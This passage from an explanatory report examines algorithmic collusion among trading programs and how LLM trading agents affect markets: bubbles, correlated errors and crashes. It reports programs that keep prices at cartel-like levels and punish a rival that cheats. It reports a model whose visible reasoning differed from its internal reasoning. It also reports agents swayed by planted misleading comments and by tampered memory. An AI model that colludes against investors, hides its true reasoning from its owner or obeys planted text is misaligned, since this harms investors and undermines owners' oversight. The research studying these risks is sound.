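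Pastushkov disputes the last point. In his simulation, 100 traders each learned how much of their wealth to invest, and trading often remained less than fully competitive. But all 100 used the same type of algorithm, so the result doesn't address the objection about different types of algorithms. Dou and colleagues' two programs earned high profits at low noise even when their learning rates differed, but both used Q-learning.

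Firms might also become similar by buying their software from the same supplier. In 2021, Dorner thought it was too early to change the law for self-learning algorithms, but considered shared suppliers a more immediate concern. A supplier that serves several competitors can coordinate them even if its software does not learn.

### Is anyone enforcing the cartel?

High profits alone don't prove that programs are colluding. A cartel's members hold back because they expect to be punished otherwise, but the programs in the high-noise simulations do so because of errors in how they evaluate their choices.

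Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, found punishment in a simulation of execution algorithms. Two programs each had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods, under the Almgren-Chriss model of price impact. Selling fast lets a program get ahead of its rival, but if both sell fast, both get worse prices. In all ten pairs, the programs learned to sell more slowly than expected under competition, which lowered costs for both.

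The researchers then forced one program to make a larger first sale, chosen to be profitable if the rival did nothing. The rival sold faster over the next four periods, and in every pair the first program lost more from this than it had gained. The rival could have earned more by responding less harshly. That strengthens the case for calling the response punishment, because a program that was only protecting its own profit would have chosen the milder response. But Koulouris and Campajola removed nearly all random price movement, so each program could infer the other's trades from the price. On a real exchange, thousands of other orders would obscure those trades.

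Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, propose a general test. They copy a running market, force one participant to cheat for one period in the copy, and leave everything else identical, including the random events to come. Any difference in the rival's behaviour is then a response to the cheating. For Q-learning programs, they found the following:

| Market | Rival's response to cheating | Did cheating pay? |
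|---|---|---|
| Product pricing | Cut its price by 1.3 times as much | No |
| Trading | None | Yes, by 23% of one period's competitive profit |
| Trading with little noise | Some extra aggression | Yes |

In the main trading test, the programs' trading moved 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, but no threat of punishment kept it there. A program that counted only current profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less than a cartel member would. The cause was the learning error that Dou and colleagues had identified. It disappeared when the programs also learned from what their other possible orders would have earned.

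These results don't rule out collusion sustained by punishment. Tran and Yu's trading market follows a standard model without information-insensitive investors, and Dou and colleagues also found no punishment when such investors were scarce. The disagreement is mainly about which market is more realistic.

The remedy depends on what keeps profits high. If it is the threat of punishment, a firm that starts competing will soon lose more than it gains, so somebody outside the market has to act. If the algorithms share a mistake, the first firm to notice can trade more aggressively and keep the gain. Until that happens, other investors lose as much as they would to a real cartel.

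### Petrol stations and Nasdaq dealers

The closest thing to a field test is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues. As Frick summarises it, stations that adopted pricing algorithms when nearby competitors had not saw no significant change in their profit margins. When the competitors adopted them too, average margins rose by almost a third. The increase took a couple of years, which suggests that the programs were learning. Human sellers in another study took about as long to reach collusive prices.

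Better demand forecasting does not easily explain the pattern, because a station that adopted an algorithm alone should also have benefited from better forecasts. But petrol stations have a few local rivals and post prices that everyone can read from the road, whereas a share on a large exchange attracts many anonymous traders. The petrol study therefore makes learned collusion more plausible in a market with a few visible dealers than in a busy order book.

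Human dealers have kept prices high in such a market. In 1994, Christie and Schultz reported that market makers on Nasdaq avoided quoting odd eighths of a dollar in 70 of 100 actively traded shares, as Han recounts. Prices then moved in steps of an eighth, or 12.5 cents, so if dealers used only even eighths, the gap between the best bid and ask was at least 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares therefore paid at least $125 above the mid-price, twice the minimum that the price steps allowed. Christie and Schultz could not rule out implicit collusion among the dealers.

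In 1997 the SEC responded with new rules on how dealers must handle customers' orders, which increased competition. By the early 2000s, the average effective half-spread for the largest New York companies was under 2 cents a share. New rules and smaller price steps explain much of the difference between the two markets, but the comparison shows no sign that automation restored anything like the dealers' minimum spread.

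### Looking for a case in securities markets

In 2023, Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* reported that there was no evidence yet of AI collusion in financial markets. Dou and colleagues mention former SEC head Gary Gensler's remark that high-frequency trading machines were already cooperating without human input, but identify no specific case. They also note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. This puts such methods on a live exchange, but one order type is very different from a group of competing speculators.

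Collusion learned by trading algorithms would be hard to find even if it existed. Goldstein wrote in 2026 that no data are available on which traders use which algorithms, so researchers can't repeat the petrol study's comparison for shares. Investigators also have little legal reason to look. Dorner explains that US courts usually want evidence of an agreement, such as messages between competitors, and tacitly colluding programs would leave none.

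An investigator could begin by looking for signs of collusion in market data. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) notes that in past auction cases, colluding bidders bid less aggressively and their bids were more closely correlated. It also warns that existing detection methods produced too many false alarms. In a stock market, a sudden burst of aggressive trading after a large price move could be a punishment, but it could equally be a reaction to news.

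Data from the program itself would be more informative. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes a test that a regulator could run on an algorithm's own data, and describes the economist Joseph Harrington's idea of inspecting the program for forbidden properties. This is one advantage over investigating human dealers, whose minds can't be inspected to see how they would have responded to a lower price.

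Tran and Yu's forced-cheating test would give the most direct answer, but it needs a copy of the market. For a program already in use, they suggest running it in a replica, or having it deviate in some real markets and comparing those markets with similar ones where it doesn't. The test also forces one program to cheat for only a single period, so it could miss a program that punishes only large or repeated cheating.

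## Trading agents built on large language models

An *LLM trading agent* uses a large language model to choose and place trades. The programs in earlier sections mostly worked from prices, order books and a numerical objective, but an LLM agent can read news, write out a plan, look up data and keep notes from one day to the next, and its owner can give it a goal in plain English. By late 2026, retail investors were using these agents with real money, while professional traders still considered them a distant prospect. Most of the evidence on how they would affect a market comes from simulations, in which the agents kept prices near fair value when they had good information but collectively pushed prices away from it when they all had the same bad information.

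### Who uses them

St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. This fits the 2025 Dutch survey, in which most institutions had no plans to introduce AI agents within a year.

Retail brokers have moved faster. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood let customers connect their own agents to its platform, and by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them, according to Robinhood (2026). The firm then announced agents that customers can set up inside its app. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, though Robinhood announced only that the agents were "coming soon"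 to eligible US customers. eToro, Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let users connect agents.

Robinhood reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. These figures don't show how much autonomous trading takes place. Roberts describes the uses as transactions, but the tools also supply market data, so most uses are probably look-ups. An agent can spend only the money in a dedicated account, and the customer has to approve each trade unless they turn approval off. A planned feature called Loops would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock.

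Robinhood's choices may also lead many customers to the same model. In the demonstration Roberts saw, users could pick from two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and the cheapest, GPT-6 Luna, was free until the end of the year. It is unclear who would be liable if agent trading went wrong. Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not giving financial advice.

### Results with real money and live prices

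The best-known public contest is Alpha Arena, in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency futures with real money. For each trade, the model gave a size, the leverage, a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan. Ren and colleagues report that most of the models lost money over the short season and that the confidence scores did not track performance.

Other tests on live prices had mixed results:

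| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepFund | One of nine models made money over 24 trading days, while the S&P 500 fell 6.9% |
| LiveTradeBench | GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost more than 30% on prediction markets |
| AI-Trader | More intelligent models in general were not better traders, and controlling risk mattered more |

A few weeks of trading can't separate skill from luck. Tests on historical prices cover longer periods, but a model may have read about the events during its training. In one study that Ren and colleagues describe, agents' returns relative to volatility fell by 51–62% when the test moved to a period after the training data ended. Another study extended the usual test of a few shares over a few months to more than 100 shares over 20 years, and most of the advantage of language-model strategies disappeared.

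Newer models have replaced several of the models tested, including GPT-4.1, so the results are weak evidence about how well an agent would trade in late 2026. Losing money also isn't a sign that a model was pursuing some other goal. In one Alpha Arena test, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. This is more worrying, because an owner who relies on the agent's explanations may misunderstand why it trades.

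### Which earlier evidence carries over

Existing testing rules are based on the assumption that a program will behave the same way after a test as it did during it. This was broadly true of the fixed rules and price forecasts that Dutch firms used in 2022, but it is less true of language models. Ren and colleagues describe a study that reran agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs in three financial tasks. Leading models repeated their results between 50% and 96% of the time. Small models almost always repeated theirs, but were only 20–42% accurate. The company that hosts a model can also update it after the trading firm has tested it.

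A trading agent can also fail because its memory is wrong. TradeTrap altered one part of a trading agent at a time, such as its record of what it owned. Small changes led to extreme concentration in a few assets and large losses, without triggering the risk controls. False entries in memory also affected decisions in later sessions. Such a fault might be harder to recognise than the one in Knight's router, which repeated a single action, because the agent could give a plausible reason for every order.

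Evidence about outside controls should carry over better, because a limit on a firm's total position works the same way however the program chose the order. The older evidence on trading costs is less useful here because it came mostly from market makers that updated their quotes within milliseconds. A retail agent that checks the market every morning provides no comparable service.

### Prices when agents have a good estimate of value

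Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its fair value began at $100, rose to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Some traders were language models, which saw a noisy estimate of fair value, and the rest bought and sold at random. A market maker always stood ready to trade. After each round,

new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / N,

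where N is the number of traders and δ (delta) is how strongly their orders move the price.

As language models replaced random traders, the price moved steadily closer to fair value. When all the traders were copies of one model, the results were:

| Model | Extra shares ordered per $1 of mispricing | Average gap between price and fair value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
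| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The gap was smallest for the model that traded most aggressively on mispricing, although it was the least capable of the three on general tests. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, a larger buy order moves the price towards $120 faster.

Random traders are a weak baseline because they have no information. The experiment shows that language models can act sensibly on a good estimate of value, as arbitrage programs already do, but not that they would improve a market where other programs and people already correct prices.

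### Prices when nobody knows the right one

Markets are also supposed to discover prices that no single trader knows. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeating an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers have maximum prices from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers have minimum prices over the same range. Each trader knows only its own limit and the history of offers and trades, and can trade once per round. If the market works perfectly, six trades take place at about $2.00 and the traders together gain $7.50.

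Struski and colleagues ran ten sessions of five rounds with each of three models. They measured the spread of trade prices around $2.00, as a percentage of that price, and the share of the possible gain that the traders achieved.

| Traders | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Trades in round 5 | Share of possible gain, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | – |
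| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

People moved close to the right price within five rounds. GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily but stayed much further from it, and the larger models showed no sustained improvement. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time without reaching a deal. In round 5, they missed about $2.50 of the possible $7.50.

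Part of the difference may come from the rules. The software picked one trader at random up to 300 times per round, which gives each of the 22 traders about 14 turns if nobody leaves. A trader that changes its offer by one cent at a time can easily use up that many turns. On a real exchange, an agent could keep adjusting its offer for hours, and market makers would be willing to trade in the meantime.

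This experiment and Ross's are compatible because they test different abilities. Ross's agents received an estimate of the right price and had someone to trade with, while Struski's had to find both a price and a partner. Struski's agents bargained so hard that many worthwhile trades never happened. Holding out for better prices can look like collusion, but Struski and colleagues warn against that reading when the agents don't reliably reach competitive prices in the first place.

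### Why studies of bubbles disagree

In a bubble, an asset's price rises far above its value because people expect it to keep rising. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in an experiment that Hommes and colleagues had run with people in 2008. Six participants forecast an asset's price for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5%, so the asset is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. Its price is

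(average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, and if everyone forecasts 200, the price is 193, so a high forecast shared by everyone produces a price nearly as high. Participants don't know this formula, and they earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The average peak prices below follow from their figures for overpricing.

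| Participants | Markets run | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 |

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles. Saxena and colleagues think a model forms bubbles only if it is capable enough to project an accelerating trend but not capable enough to work out the fair value and stick to it. Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when they switched off its reasoning. Gemini's perfect result may come partly from memory, because it sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its instructions.

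Mixing models made markets less predictable. Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets that combined six models. Only two of the six formed bubbles on their own, but about half of the mixed markets produced one. They also placed one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Gemini began by forecasting 60, then started predicting the others' forecasts and following the trend. It earned 536 points per period, against 388 for the Qwen agents, and prices rose and crashed faster than in a market of Qwen agents alone. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously. It earned only 320 points and made the swings gentler.

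Gemini behaved partly like Flo, Hall's imaginary program, in that it gained by studying other traders and made prices less stable. But it was rewarded for accurate forecasts, and nothing suggests that it was trying to cause a crash.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, had agents buy and sell in markets with one auction per period for 20 periods. Some markets had 20 agents running the same model, one of 14 tested, and others had 24 agents split evenly between two models. The agents expected recent price changes to continue, sold winning shares too soon and held on to losing ones, as people tend to do. During bubbles, their written plans mentioned chasing the trend and riding the bubble. Instructions discouraging these habits made bubbles smaller, and instructions encouraging them made bubbles larger.

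Other studies were more reassuring. According to Saxena and colleagues, Henning and colleagues and Muntoni both found in 2025 that older models formed fewer bubbles than people, and Wang and colleagues found that newer reasoning models kept prices close to fair value. The choice of model explains much of the disagreement, since models in the table above produced both extremes under identical rules. Testing only one kind of model per market can also miss the instability that comes from mixing different kinds.

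Market rules also affect how large bubbles can grow. In Saxena's market, nobody needs money to push up the price, which can reach 955 before a hidden cap on forecasts stops it. Ouyang and Sui's traders can't bid the price up nearly as far, because they can't borrow and begin with 25 units of cash for each share, and a share is worth 14. Ouyang and Sui also changed the size of the bubbles by deliberately changing the wording of the instructions, while Saxena and colleagues kept close to what Hommes's human participants had read. Whether language models cause bubbles therefore depends on which models people use, what they tell them to do and how much they let them borrow.

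### Why shared errors do not cancel

If traders make independent mistakes, some pay too much and others too little, and the mistakes mostly cancel. Suppose each of N traders misjudges a share's value by a random amount with variance σ², and the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ (rho). The variance of their average error adds N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, then divides by N²:

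[ Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² ] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The part divided by N shrinks as more traders join, but ρσ² stays the same. If a typical trader is wrong by $1 (σ = $1), the typical error of the group's average is:

| Number of traders | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 10 | $0.32 | $0.73 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $0.70 |
| 10,000 | $0.01 | $0.69 |

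The correlation of 0.48 follows from measurements by Ross and colleagues. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations, removed the part of each order that responded to the gap between price and fair value, and compared what was left. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of traders is equivalent to only about two independent ones (1/0.48). In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) cite a prediction-market study in which ten language models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

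The correlation was higher between more capable models, and whether two models had the same developer made no significant difference. Investors who choose models from different developers may therefore get less variety than they expect. Hall worried that firms would converge on the best design, but Ross's results suggest that capable models from different developers may behave alike even if nobody copies a design.

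The correlation between real agents' *errors* may well be lower than 0.48. The situations varied in recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, and two sensible traders might respond to these in the same way without either being wrong. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model in each situation, which removes some of the random variation that would make individual orders differ. The link with capability is based on only 21 pairs of models.

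Agents can act alike without imitating one another. Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did because they relied mostly on their own information. Another study found that models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. These findings are consistent if the danger comes from shared sources, since agents that ignore one another but read the same report will still tend to trade in the same direction.

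Ross and colleagues tested this by showing every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high. Suppose the estimate is a correct $120 and the price is $100. An agent should buy, but if it believes the estimate is 25% too high, it will value the share at $96 and sell. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and fair value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

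With neutral comments, every order moved the price in the right direction. With misleading comments, the share fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. Volatility also increased with the share of language models, even when the comments were neutral.

This was a severe test because the comments were unanimous, continued throughout, and included instructions to trade on the lower estimate. In a real market, some traders would check the claim and buy the underpriced shares. Adding more language models is therefore most likely to cause harm when the models control much of the trading, depend on the same source, and face few traders with independent information.

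### A simulated crash and its remedies

Shared errors are more dangerous when they cause sudden selling. Wang and Saxena recorded how three recent models managed a single shareholding, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. All three models sold the entire holding after reading one false headline. With 400 such agents, the headline caused a crash in every run because their sell orders arrived at almost the same time.

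A crash can also deepen without false news. In another test, a simulated market fell 9.2%, about as much as in 2010, and 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened the drop to 17.3%. If the 9.2% is treated as an outside shock, the earlier formula for runaway selling gives a feedback gain of 1 − 9.2/17.3, or about 0.47. The gain is well below 1, so the extra selling dies out, but it still nearly doubles the fall.

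The trading pause that US exchanges use for shares of large companies never started in 300 runs with a false headline, possibly because it starts only after quotes have stayed at the edge of the permitted price band for 15 seconds, and the agents sold all at once. Automatic halts that did not wait for the language model, together with strict loss limits set outside the model, removed both effects.

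Designers don't always include these familiar safeguards. Wang and Saxena examined seven academic trading agents with published code, and none enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. Commercial products can be stricter. Robinhood lets customers limit how much an agent can trade at a time, but these individual limits would not stop thousands of customers' agents from selling together.

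The figure of 400 agents has no direct equivalent in a real market. The effect depends on the size of the agents' holdings relative to everyone else's and on how quickly other traders buy when prices fall. Many small retail accounts could have little effect on the share prices of the biggest companies but a large effect on a thinly traded share.

### Official assessments in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Bank of England said it saw no systemic risk at present. Robinhood opened its platform to agents seven months later, so the Bank's statement doesn't cover what retail agents have done since.

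Breeden warned about agents reacting in unison in a June 2026 speech. She also raised the idea of market-wide kill switches, which would go beyond those that individual firms already have for their own programs. Wang and Saxena report that, in the same month, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the SEC 13 questions about AI agents on brokers' platforms, including whether they might herd. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. The survey covered banks' AI models in general, not only trading agents.

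Hall's renewed warnings in November 2026, like Breeden's, were about what agents could do. The simulations make some of these warnings more plausible, but they don't show that the harm has begun.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, states in its summary that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of them. These are observed events, unlike the scenarios in the speeches. However, the summary connects them to cyberattacks, operational failures and dependence on common technology providers, and doesn't attribute any market disturbance to trading agents.

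The same summary does describe similar strategies worsening a real market move that autumn. Many hedge funds had borrowed heavily to make similar trades in government bonds, and the Bank's market contacts suggested that funds reducing these positions had helped push up French bond yields. UK government bond markets continued to function well.

We don't yet know whether language-model agents herd in live markets. Ren and colleagues note that standard measures of herding exist, including how closely different agents' holdings move together, but that none of the studies they reviewed had applied them to agents trading live. Brokers that host thousands of agents could apply these measures, since they can see which model each agent uses and what it buys.
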